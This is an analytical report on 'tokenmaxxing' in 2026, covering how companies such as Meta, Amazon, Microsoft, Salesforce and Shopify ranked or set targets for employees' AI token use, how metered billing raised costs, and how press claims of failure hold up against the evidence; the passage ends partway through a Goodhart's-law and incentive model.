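# Tokenmaxxing: what companies got for their 2026 surge in AI spending

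## What tokenmaxxing was, and the terms needed to judge it

Tokenmaxxing is the practice of using as many AI tokens as possible, either as a goal in itself or as a sign of productivity. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies bill customers by the number used. The suffix -maxxing comes from internet slang and means pushing some quality as far as it will go. In early 2026 the practice spread through technology companies, mostly among software engineers, and some employers encouraged it with rankings, minimums and performance reviews. By late July the business press was reporting that it had failed.

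Writers have used the word for two different things. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, described a trend of treating token use as a measure of productivity, which managers do. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (AP), in *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026), meant using the most tokens, which employees do. The two are linked by the usage target, which is a ranking, minimum or review criterion that depends on how much AI an employee uses. An engineer may run up an enormous bill because the work calls for it or to avoid looking idle, and it would be a mistake to judge the first kind of use by evidence about the second.

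The argument for tracking token use is that it is easy to count and might indicate value, which is harder to measure. Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at the e-commerce company Shopify, called its ranking of token spending "a cool proxy for value" in First Round's *From Memo to Movement*, but added that Shopify set no quota and that he did not want people gaming the ranking with scripts. The argument against is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Kahn (2026) applied it to the rankings in *Tokenmaxxing is over*. DORA, a research group that studies how software teams perform, granted that a ranking can push people to learn new tools but held that activity metrics alone give too little context to judge anyone's performance. Employees, not management, built the rankings at Meta and Amazon, and Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its ranking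 was a beta version that only some staff used.

### Tokens and agents

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English text that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies by language and model. Kahn mistakenly put a token at about a word and a half, which doubles any estimate of how much text a token count represents.

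Providers set separate prices for the text that goes into a model (input tokens) and the text that comes out (output tokens). Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning does not appear in the answer, but OpenAI bills it as output, so a one-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

Someone typing questions into a chatbot uses relatively few tokens. In a March 2026 column that also ran in The Star as *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use*, a New York Times columnist estimated that a student might use 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, to write an essay, including several rounds of revision. The columnist also cited an estimate from Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, that a single AI agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. That is equivalent to 70,000 student essays a week, or nearly 1,200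 tokens a second.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a software bug. The model reads the request and asks for a file, which the program fetches. The model then reads the file, proposes a change, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. The engineer does not need to be present, and the agent can also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

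The large token counts come mostly from rereading. A model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the program sends it the whole context again, which consists of the instructions, the files and the record of everything done so far. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each of 50 steps ends with 70,000 tokens of distinct text. But the model has read 20,000 tokens at the first step, 21,000 at the second and so on up to 69,000 at the last, for a total of more than 2.2 million. Providers store the repeated part and charge less when the model reads it again, which is known as a cache read.

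Token counts at the top of the rankings therefore bear little relation to how much text people wrote or will ever read. The Times columnist had used only a few million tokens after coding with an agent for four or five hours a day. The heaviest user at OpenAI used 210 billion in one week that March. At Erdil's rate, that would take 300 agents running around the clock. One cannot tell from the count whether the tokens went to a large and valuable project or to many agents repeating steps without making progress.

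### From flat fees to metered billing

Whether this cost an employer money depended on the contract. Many companies had been paying for AI tools by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each employee. In spring 2026, two important suppliers moved their business customers towards metered billing, which charges for each token used.

GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, explained why it was making the change for its coding assistant, Copilot. Under the old plan, a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same amount. GitHub had been covering much of the difference and said it could no longer do so. From 1 June a business seat still cost $19 a month, but the fee now bought $19 in credits, which users spend according to the number of tokens they use. (GitHub raised the allowance to $30 for the first three months.)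 When a company's pooled credits run out, it can pay for more or stop.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went further. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that the company was replacing large customers' fixed subscriptions as their contracts came up for renewal. Under the new contracts, customers paid a seat fee of $10 or $20 a month for access alone, plus Anthropic's standard rates for every token. They also had to commit to a monthly sum that Anthropic set from its own estimate of their use.

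Under a flat fee, the supplier absorbed the extra cost when an employee left an agent running overnight, but under metered billing the employer pays it. The same habits could therefore produce a much bigger bill after a renewal, so a jump in spending doesn't by itself prove that use rose as much. Anthropic's switch to metered billing may explain some of the overruns that companies reported in May, but GitHub's came too late to explain them.

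### Timeline

In *The Pulse*, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz says the earliest ranking he knew of was Shopify's, from 2025. Most of what followed happened within five months of 2026, ending with Lichtenberg's Fortune article *‘You just hired a million bad employees’* (2026) and the AP report a few days later.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Shopify ranks staff by spending on tokens | First Round |
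| March 2026 | New York Times column on tokenmaxxing | The Star |
| 6 April 2026 | The news site The Information reports on Meta's ranking, which goes offline two days later | Munis |
| May 2026 | Reports of AI costs overrunning budgets, Uber's among them | Kahn |
| 29 May 2026 | Amazon closes its ranking | Fortune |
| 1 June 2026 | Metered billing begins for GitHub Copilot | GitHub |
| 24 July 2026 | Fortune article on the failure of tokenmaxxing | Lichtenberg |
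| 28 July 2026 | AP report, first dated 27 July, in its updated form | ABC News |

Accounts differ on when tokenmaxxing ended. Kahn declared it over on 28 May, but on 7 August Uber's technology chief still spoke of "coming to the end" of the era, as quoted in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). Counting AI use continued after the rankings ended. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that in late October Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers, conceding that AI metrics have flaws but keeping them.

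### Waste, output and return

Saying that tokenmaxxing failed can mean that employees wasted tokens, that heavy use did not raise output, or that companies earned too little on the money they spent. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, but press coverage mixes them, often within a paragraph. In Lichtenberg's article, a startup founder's remark about waste, that "80% of tokens today do nothing", appears close to complaints about poor returns. O'Brien's article opens with costs rising faster than productivity, then reports a consultant's complaint that people use expensive models to write emails and an executive's charge that companies get no value at all.

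A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let W be the value of an engineer's usual work in a month, g the fraction by which AI raises it, and T the month's token bill. The company comes out ahead if

g × W > T

Thawar made a similar calculation in 2025, when he said that a 10% gain in productivity for $1,000 a month was too cheap. The gain exceeds the cost for any engineer whose work is worth more than $10,000 a month. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said he would be alarmed if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. If the engineer's work is worth what the company pays for it, those tokens must raise output by half to break even. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens, which would have to double the engineer's output to break even.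 He put the gain at five to ten times. Munis reported both remarks, and neither man offered a measurement with them.

Wasted tokens count toward T, the token bill. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $15,000 a month and AI raises that by 10%, or $1,500. If the token bill is $1,000, the company comes out $500 ahead, even if $800 of the bill bought nothing useful. Cutting that $800 would save money, but a figure like "80% of tokens do nothing" doesn't prove that the company lost money. A company can also lose money without wasting tokens, if an engineer uses them carefully to produce 50% more software but no customer wants the extra features. The formula doesn't capture this because it assumes that additional work is worth as much as the usual work, and much of the dispute over returns is about whether that is true. Kahn reported that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the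 company struggled to connect some workers' higher productivity with any effect on the company as a whole.

Testing for waste requires knowing what the tokens were used for, which a bill doesn't show. The clearest cases are tasks that nobody wanted done. A Microsoft engineer, for example, told Orosz about having an AI tool prototype features only to throw them away. Inefficiency is harder to spot because the task was real, but the agent took more steps than necessary, or a frontier model (one of the most capable and expensive available) did a job that a cheap one could have done. Model routing fixes the second problem by sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. Logs of employees' requests can reveal pointless tasks, and running the same task with different models or different amounts of context can measure inefficiency. Engineers' own accounts are good evidence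 that waste happened but poor evidence of how much.

Output is measured by counting completed work. In software, the usual unit is the merged pull request, a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues have accepted. This is a better measure than tokens, but people can inflate it by splitting their work into small pieces, which Orosz compares to programmers padding their code when managers counted lines. Salesforce took a similar view in April when it introduced its own metric, arguing that what people do with tokens matters more than how many they use, according to Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026). Even a sound count doesn't show whether AI caused the output. If heavy users merge more changes, AI may have made them faster, or the busiest engineers may simply use more of everything. Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI helps somewhat. A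 controlled test, which assigns the tool at random, settles the question for the people and tasks in the test, but few tests are long or large enough to resemble the work of an engineer with a dozen agents.

Return is the value a company gains from its AI spending compared with the cost, and it is the hardest of these to observe. The evidence has to come from company accounts, surveys of executives and economic statistics, where AI is one influence among many. By August the effort to measure return was called "tokenomics", according to The Star's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026). Kahn relayed an argument from the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar that a new general-purpose technology often lowers productivity at first, while companies spend money working out how to use it. Factories gained little from electricity until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged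 the floor. If AI follows the same course, returns would be poor in 2026 and improve later. Returns would also be poor if companies had spent the money badly, and a single year's accounts cannot distinguish the two cases.

Spending limits are a more direct check. If a company caps what its engineers may spend on tokens and their output holds steady, the tokens they gave up probably added little. If output falls, at least some of those tokens were useful, and the company has to decide whether they were worth the price.

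## What the Fortune report rests on: anonymous remarks and executives' opinions

Fortune headlined Lichtenberg's 24 July article with the claim that the tokenmaxxing era had "delivered the opposite of what it promised". The idea comes from an essay by George Sivulka, founder of the AI startup Hebbia, who wrote that AI "was supposed to replace human labor" and did the opposite. He meant that people had become cheaper than software and that AI was creating more jobs than it eliminated. This claim about labor costs doesn't imply that engineers who used a lot of AI got less done, and Lichtenberg gave no output figures for any company.

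He relied on Sivulka's essay, on remarks the Swiss bank UBS had gathered from unnamed executives, on stories about Amazon and Ford, and on complaints by Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. The UBS remarks are the best of this evidence. The Amazon story appears to be a mistake.

### A bill that grew 50-fold

UBS held its annual event for private AI and software companies in Menlo Park, California, in mid-July, and The Information broadcast *On the Ground at UBS' Private AI, Software and Internet Conference* (2026) from it. An executive of one AI firm told the bank's analysts that the firm had spent $20,000 on Anthropic's models in December and was about to cross $1 million in July. That is a 50-fold rise in seven months. At a steady pace, the bill would have grown by about 75% a month, doubling in a little under six weeks.

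This growth is fast even for 2026. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the AP that token costs at the big businesses her firm advises were doubling almost every other month, according to ABC News. At that pace, costs would rise about 11-fold in seven months. But the AI firm started from very little. At the $200 per developer per month that Wang used as an illustration, $20,000 covers 100 developers for a month.

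The executive's figure also lacks most of the context needed to interpret it. The firm may have hired many people between December and July, or it may run its own product on Claude, so that part of the bill would rise with sales. Anthropic was also moving large customers to metered billing during those months. Any of these would raise spending even if no one was tokenmaxxing.

The executive did not complain about results either. "We're not throttling back, we don't want people to stop using it," the executive said. The quoted remark doesn't judge the returns as good or bad. The firm had begun sending alerts about heavy use and planned to keep administrative staff off frontier models, so it evidently thought some of the spending was unnecessary. It would presumably have gone further if it had believed that most of the million dollars bought nothing.

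Lichtenberg wrote that nearly every executive at the event privately confirmed Sivulka's thesis that agents are failing on an industrial scale, but none of the remarks he quoted described an agent that failed. One executive said that the firm's own engineers had no token budgets, though "every single customer conversation is about this". Others talked about sending simple work to cheaper models. These firms sell AI products, so they had a reason to present cost as a problem they could solve, and one said it could pass savings on to clients.

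### Sivulka's theory of wasted tokens

Sivulka's essay does describe how agents can waste money. An employee gives an agent a vague instruction, and the agent gets the task wrong and calls itself again to repair the result, using more tokens with each repair. Sivulka calls these repetitions loops, describes them as "spending tokens on spending tokens", and blames the people giving the instructions. "Maybe 1 in 100 employees knows how to give AI context," he writes, and the other 99 will produce loops. When a company hires people, a bad process spreads slowly because hiring takes time, but agents can repeat a bad instruction until it has cost millions. His remedy is better management, above all tests that define a good result.

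The mechanism is plausible, but a loop doesn't necessarily waste tokens, because repeated attempts may produce a working program. Sivulka reports no comparison of the same task done with good and bad instructions, so his essay cannot show how many extra tokens bad instructions use.

Sivulka's numbers have no data behind them either. He introduces 1 in 100 with "maybe", which Lichtenberg left out. He bases the claim that 80% of tokens do nothing on an analogy with X, which he says performed better after Elon Musk cut 80% of its staff. Even if that is true of X, it isn't evidence about tokens. The 80% also fits poorly with his idea of the "100X token", instructions so good that they cut an agent's effort by orders of magnitude. If 80% of tokens did nothing, removing them all would cut a bill to a fifth of its size, but a hundredfold saving requires 99% of tokens to be avoidable. Perhaps he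 has particular jobs in mind, but he doesn't give an example.

Lichtenberg left out the passage that matters most for tokenmaxxing, in which Sivulka makes an exception for programming. He calls coding the "one breakout AI use case" and says it "made every engineer better", because coding has a built-in test: the code either runs or it doesn't. Ali Ansari, chief executive of the model-training firm Micro1, made the same exception in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, where he welcomed the turn against tokenmaxxing but said that AI "only works for coding". If Sivulka and Ansari are right, the software engineers who did most of the tokenmaxxing were also the employees most likely to get something for their tokens.

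Lichtenberg also changed a claim about timing. Sivulka wrote that the hype cycle around tokenmaxxing lasted less than a month, but Lichtenberg wrote that spending exploded and then collapsed within a month. The UBS executive with the million-dollar bill contradicts Lichtenberg's version a few lines later.

Sivulka has a commercial interest, because Hebbia sells AI to large organizations, including the investment firms BlackRock and KKR and the US Air Force. He ends by predicting enormous growth for "AI transformation companies", which would teach enterprises to manage agents. He also thanks Claude Fable 5 for help with the draft.

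### The $500 million month

Lichtenberg dates the end of tokenmaxxing to an announcement by Amazon, which he says "famously disclosed a $500 million loss" for a single month because its agents were out of control. Amazon does not appear to have disclosed such a loss. The figure goes back to May, when an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million in a month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Axios named neither the consultant nor the client. The consultant described spending rather than a loss and did not mention agents.

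Fortune had already published the correct version on 18 June, when *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the story to a consultant's client, as Axios had. The article also includes an interview with Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, but does not connect Amazon with the $500 million. DeSantis called cost shock a normal phase in adopting a new technology and compared it to the early days of cloud computing.

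Amazon's name may have come from social media. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude AI* mentioned in the same paragraph that some X users suspected Amazon and that Amazon had scrapped its ranking of employees by AI use. Someone could easily have conflated the two. Amazon seems not to have publicly confirmed or denied the figure, and Fortune's article still carried no correction on 23 November.

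The overruns reporters have traced to Amazon are much smaller. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes a project that used Claude to match author records with product listings. It ran 860% over budget, nobody noticed for five months, and the deployment failed. Amazon confirmed this overrun, according to TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude*. A financial auditing tool overshot its budget by about $541,000, and a delivery system added $134,000. Together the three cases come to about $2.5 million, or 0.5% of the sum in Lichtenberg's article. All three projects were badly supervised, and these accounts don't connect them with employees competing to use the most tokens.

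Other reported figures give reason to doubt that any company spent $500 million on Claude in a month. A headline in the newsletter AI to ROI (2026) put Anthropic's expected revenue for the second quarter at $10.9 billion, or about $3.6 billion a month. If the month fell in that quarter, this one customer would have supplied about a seventh of Anthropic's revenue. At Wang's $200 per developer, the company would have needed 2.5 million developers. UBS heard of an extreme case in which a single user cost an employer $35,000 in a month, but it would take more than 14,000 such users to reach $500 million. Leaked records that 404 Media obtained from half a dozen companies show that one had tripled its AI spending to more than $15 million a month.

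The consultant's story could still be true, but the bill would be extraordinary, and the only evidence for it is one anonymous person's remark about another unnamed party.

### Ford's engineers

Lichtenberg's other example is that Ford "hired back" veteran engineers, known inside the company as gray beards, to work alongside AI. That hiring had nothing to do with token bills. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that Ford hired them over three years, starting well before companies ranked employees by token use. Some had worked at Ford before, and others came from its suppliers.

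Ford's problem was the quality of its cars, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. The veterans review designs for likely failures before they reach the factory, train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers and that AI is only as good as the information used to train it. Ford's experience is consistent with Sivulka's view that AI needs expert guidance, but it is not evidence about spending.

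Ford hasn't retreated from AI either. It has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, where an AI system checks things like hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. Rogelberg quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, complaining that AI costs more than human labor, but Catanzaro wasn't talking about Ford.

### Karp and Nadella

Karp argued on CNBC on 1 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had mispriced their services (Quartz, 2026) and had "completely, irresponsibly, oversold" their models. He said businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value while the AI companies got hold of their intellectual property. Karp described this as "reporting" what other executives thought, but he named none of them and gave no figures.

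Karp was there to promote an alternative. Palantir had just announced a partnership with Nvidia to supply AI systems built on Nvidia's open models. Palantir also charges customers a share of the value it creates for them, and Karp asked on air why the AI companies charged for tokens if their product was so valuable. Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, replied that an electric company charges for each unit of electricity, whatever the customer does with it. He is right that we can learn little about whether a buyer profits from how the seller charges. Kahn also pointed out that companies worried about their token bills can hardly be said to "chillax", as Karp put it. He added that some companies were reporting value from AI, particularly in software development and customer service, but he gave no figures for this either.

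Lichtenberg presented Sivulka's argument as an echo of Karp's, but the two opinions may not be independent. In his essay, Sivulka describes Palantir as the model of a company that sells "transformation", and both men would gain if enterprises decided that buying tokens was not enough.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a different complaint in July, though press coverage often put it next to Karp's. He called it the "Reverse Information Paradox", after a puzzle that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Raj (2026), in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*, explains that in Arrow's version a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, but after seeing it has no need to pay. Nadella argued that a company buying AI pays for its tokens and also gives away knowledge, because models can learn from employees' prompts and especially from their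 corrections.

If Nadella is right, companies give up more for AI than the money they are billed. That would lower their return, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had wasted tokens. It is also unclear how often companies give up their data this way. Kahn notes that the leading AI companies' policies rule out training on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud environment that Nadella recommended as protection. Nolan still found Nadella's argument surprising, since Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

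Nadella had been more candid about tokenmaxxing itself on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. He said there was "a lot" of it at Microsoft and admitted, "I'm a tokenmaxxer too, it's addictive," according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly*. He advised against using frontier models for "non-frontier problems" and recommended a Microsoft Copilot feature that picks the model automatically. Around the same time, Microsoft was ending employees' licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and moving those employees to Copilot.

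Karp and Nadella may be right, but they have a stake in the answer, so their statements need support from people who have no stake or the opposite one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has the opposite one, since his company sells tokens and has little reason to exaggerate its customers' unhappiness with the price. In May he said he was "excited" to see what tokenmaxxing startups would do. By early June he was calling corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported.

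### How widespread the worry was

Lichtenberg's broadest figure is UBS's estimate that token costs were a real concern for about 60% of organizations. The bank had added that the number "now feels higher". The estimate came from interviews with about 13 corporate technology executives, according to *UBS*, a summary of the bank's June report by the cryptocurrency newswire BlockBeats. Sixty percent of that group is about eight executives, and even if UBS had picked the 13 at random, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 82%.

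Writers also disagree about what the 60% were doing. According to BlockBeats' summary, they regarded costs as a substantial issue. According to 赵's *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about a UBS note of 23 June, they had already limited AI spending in some way. A company can easily regard costs as a substantial issue without limiting its AI spending, or the reverse.

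A larger survey supports the findings of UBS's interviews. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) polled at least 500 American decision-makers and found that a majority of senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. EY sells advice on such matters, but given the size of its sample and Altman's concession, there is little reason to doubt that many companies were worried about their bills by the summer.

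But worry about a bill is weak evidence about what the money bought. A finance chief who budgeted $1 million and receives a bill for $4 million will be alarmed whether or not the engineers produced more. Nearly all the executives UBS interviewed said adoption was speeding up. The bank saw ordinary cost management aimed at obvious waste, and did not conclude that AI had failed its customers. Some companies told UBS that they could see gains, such as more code from their engineers or fewer calls to customer service, and so had little reason to impose strict limits. In August, Wallstreetcn's *UBS Corporate Survey* (2026) reported that companies had begun to calculate returns more carefully but had not cut their AI budgets.

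Companies can keep paying out of habit or fear of falling behind, so continued spending doesn't prove that the returns were good. The executives' testimony is enough to show that bills rose quickly and that budgets hadn't allowed for the increase, but not whether the spending paid off, because none of the people Lichtenberg quoted compared a company's token bill with the value of the work it paid for.

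## Accounts from companies that ranked staff by AI use

Employees knew better than the executives in Lichtenberg's article what the tokens were used for. In spring 2026, people at Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce told reporters that they or their colleagues had used AI for unnecessary work because their employer was tracking AI use. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously. Shopify had ranked its staff earlier than any of these companies, apparently with less trouble.

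### Meta

A Meta employee built a ranking called Claudeonomics on the company's intranet. It drew on company data about more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to Munis. In 30 days Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens, which Gergely Orosz valued at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though he assumed Meta paid much less. Use averaged about 700 million tokens per person, which is what Erdil thought a single agent would use in a week of running nonstop. The heaviest user used 281 billion tokens, which at Erdil's rate would take more than 90 agents running nonstop for the 30 days.

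Engineers at Meta told Orosz that the people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. Colleagues could check this because Meta lets staff read one another's prompts. The engineers also said many developers ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little or nothing. One engineer suspected that careless AI-written code had caused some outages.

The ranking went offline in April, two days after The Information reported on it. According to a notice in its place, it was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company. Orosz wrote that Meta had abolished the ranking and guessed that the company had noticed the waste. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked to by the company.

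Meta continued to measure AI use on a separate official dashboard for software engineers. In 2025 Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. Early in 2026, Meta began requiring engineers to use AI tools, according to 龙's Wallstreetcn article *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, which draws on The Information. Token use was one of several hundred metrics in Meta's performance system, so it may have carried very little weight, but some employees concluded that a high count would earn them a good rating.

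Bosworth, the technology chief who had said there was "no limit" on his best engineer's spending, warned staff in an April memo not to use AI tools for their own sake and wrote that token use did not measure impact. Meta formally changed its policy on 1 September, when two other executives told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Managers were to look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. By then AI agents contributed to 93% of Meta's code changes, which left little room to increase adoption.

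Meta's new review guidelines dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion, along with the label "AI Native", according to a WIRED report cited in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026). A Meta spokesman called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions. Some employees disagreed. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can track AI use without using it to rate anyone, but employees act on what they believe their managers are looking at.

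One long-serving engineer told Orosz that the ranking's goal was to produce training data, "even if no one said it out loud". More AI use creates more records of agents doing real work, and Meta could train its next coding model on them. This is speculation, and it doesn't fit well with Meta's account that an employee built the ranking independently. Records of people asking for programs they don't want would also seem to be poor training data.

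### Amazon

Amazon's management wanted more than 80% of the company's developers to use AI every week. A group of employees built a ranking called Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI tool for writing software. Users also earned internal badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were inflating their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can sort email, start code deployments and post in Slack. "Some people are just using MeshClaw to maximise their token usage," one employee said, as quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. This quote and the accounts in Ars Technica's reprint of the Financial Times report, *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI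 tools* (2026), all describe what other people did. 404 Media later found employees who admitted that they had cheated, including one who did so after managers complained about the employee's low AI use.

Amazon said the figures did not count in performance reviews. Employees believed managers looked at them anyway, and one said there was "so much pressure" to use the tools. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, could not establish that high use earned anyone at Amazon much more than "brownie points". If it didn't, a badge and the belief that managers were checking the figures were enough to make people run pointless agents.

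Amazon gave different reasons for closing the ranking on 29 May. It told staff that Kirorank had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told employees that inflated use had cost the company money. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* quotes him as saying, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon described Kirorank to the press as an unapproved beta version built by employees who wanted to "drive awareness" of AI.

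Treadwell's remark is the best evidence of waste from any of these companies, because a senior manager has little reason to exaggerate such a problem to his own staff. The defense that employees may have built Kirorank themselves is weaker, because Amazon set the 80% goal and the ranking would have mattered less without pressure to use AI.

Amazon now uses a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI to write useful code. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We may be flying blind’* that the company said in June that it discouraged using tokens to measure developers' productivity. But it has not abandoned token counts. In the October memo that kept AI metrics despite their flaws, its engineering leaders wrote that such measures had correlated well with the outputs that matter. They thought it appropriate for engineers and managers to consult them "with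 care and judgement".

According to Tilo, the leaders' reason was that long-term results arrive late and are hard to attribute. They advised managers to find out why AI wasn't helping the lowest tenth of users, and to check whether the highest tenth's delivery had risen to match their use. This is a sensible way to read a token count, because it treats an extreme figure as a reason to ask questions. But the memo doesn't say whether the figures enter formal reviews. Amazon also published no data on the correlation, which may only reflect how busy the teams were.

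*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a more useful change from the memo's introduction, which says that if AI doesn't help with an engineer's work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document why. Someone with a low count can then explain it instead of inflating it.

### Microsoft and Salesforce

The Microsoft engineer who told Orosz about prototyping features only to throw them away was fairly new and worried about job security. The engineer built the prototypes to avoid being someone who "uses too little AI", and had no ambition to reach the top of the company's internal ranking. Microsoft has had the ranking since January 2026, as well as dashboards that track token use and the share of code AI has written.

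The engineer would also ask AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, waiting ten times as long for the reply, and give an agent jobs that were much faster to do by hand, "then watch it fail". These habits waste the engineer's working time as well as tokens, whereas a discarded prototype mostly wastes tokens. In the earlier formula, they raise the token bill T and lower the gain g.

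Some of Microsoft's most senior engineers ranked in the top five, and vice presidents ranked in the top 20, although neither group had written much code before. AI may have let people who spend their days in meetings build software again, or they may have been playing with it. The ranking cannot show which. Microsoft later limited what engineers could spend and told them that maximizing AI use was not its goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

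Salesforce, which sells business software, set a minimum for spending on AI tools. An engineer there told Orosz about a desktop widget that showed each person's spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to the amount the company expected. The expected amount was then $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Orosz inferred that anyone who spent less than $170 a month risked being flagged. Staff responded by asking the tools to build things unrelated to their jobs.

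A $170 minimum can't cause much waste by itself, because it adds at most $170 to anyone's spending. But Salesforce also let employees look up what any colleague had spent, and many used this to find the average and spend slightly more. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, the average would grow by 80% in a year without anyone trying to spend the most. Salesforce had upper limits, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button, and some engineering groups had recently removed theirs.

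This account comes from a single engineer. Salesforce introduced its own measure of work done with AI that same month, but it isn't clear whether the minimums stayed in place.

### Shopify

Shopify also ranked people by AI spending, and its managers took AI use into account in performance reviews, according to the New York Times column in The Star. Shopify replied that token use was only one of the things it looked at.

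Shopify differed in that Thawar, the head of engineering, contacted the heaviest spenders to ask what they were building. Orosz points out that an engineer who had been using tokens for show would have found this embarrassing. Shopify also installed what Thawar calls circuit breakers, which cut off a person's access when spending jumps within a day. The person can restore it if the jump was deliberate. The breakers have caught agents running out of control and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems.

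Shopify has since renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing for the top. Thawar also learned more from seeing who had the highest cost per token than from seeing who had spent the most overall. He found that the developers with a high cost per token were doing in-depth work. An agent that rereads the same files all night has a low cost per token because it runs mostly on discounted cache reads.

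Orosz presents Shopify as the company that got this right, and its approach does look better designed. But his evidence about Shopify comes from the executive who ran the effort, while the stories of waste elsewhere come from engineers. Shopify also had bad output despite paying close attention to spending. In September its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained about "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review.

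### Why a usage target invites waste

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them to control the economy. For the familiar wording about measures that become targets, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

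When nobody is watching token counts, engineers with more work for an agent tend to use more tokens, so the count gives some indication of how much work was done. Once status depends on the count, engineers have a reason to raise it, and using more tokens on the same work is far easier than doing more work. A manager who sees a high count can no longer tell which happened.

Token counts were a poor guide to output even without a usage target, and a target makes them less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools that had set no target. Among weeks in which engineers made similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code), a week at the 90th percentile of token use involved 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th.

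In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out how such a target affects the rest of a person's job. The worker in their model has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher, for instance, prepares pupils for tests and also teaches them to think, but only test scores are easy to count.

In a simple version, an engineer spends *a* hours on work that shows up in the measure and *b* hours on work that doesn't, such as reviewing a colleague's design. The hours are equally tiring, so their cost to the engineer, C, depends only on the total. If the employer pays a reward *s* for each measured hour, the engineer chooses *a* and *b* to maximize

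s × a − C(a + b)

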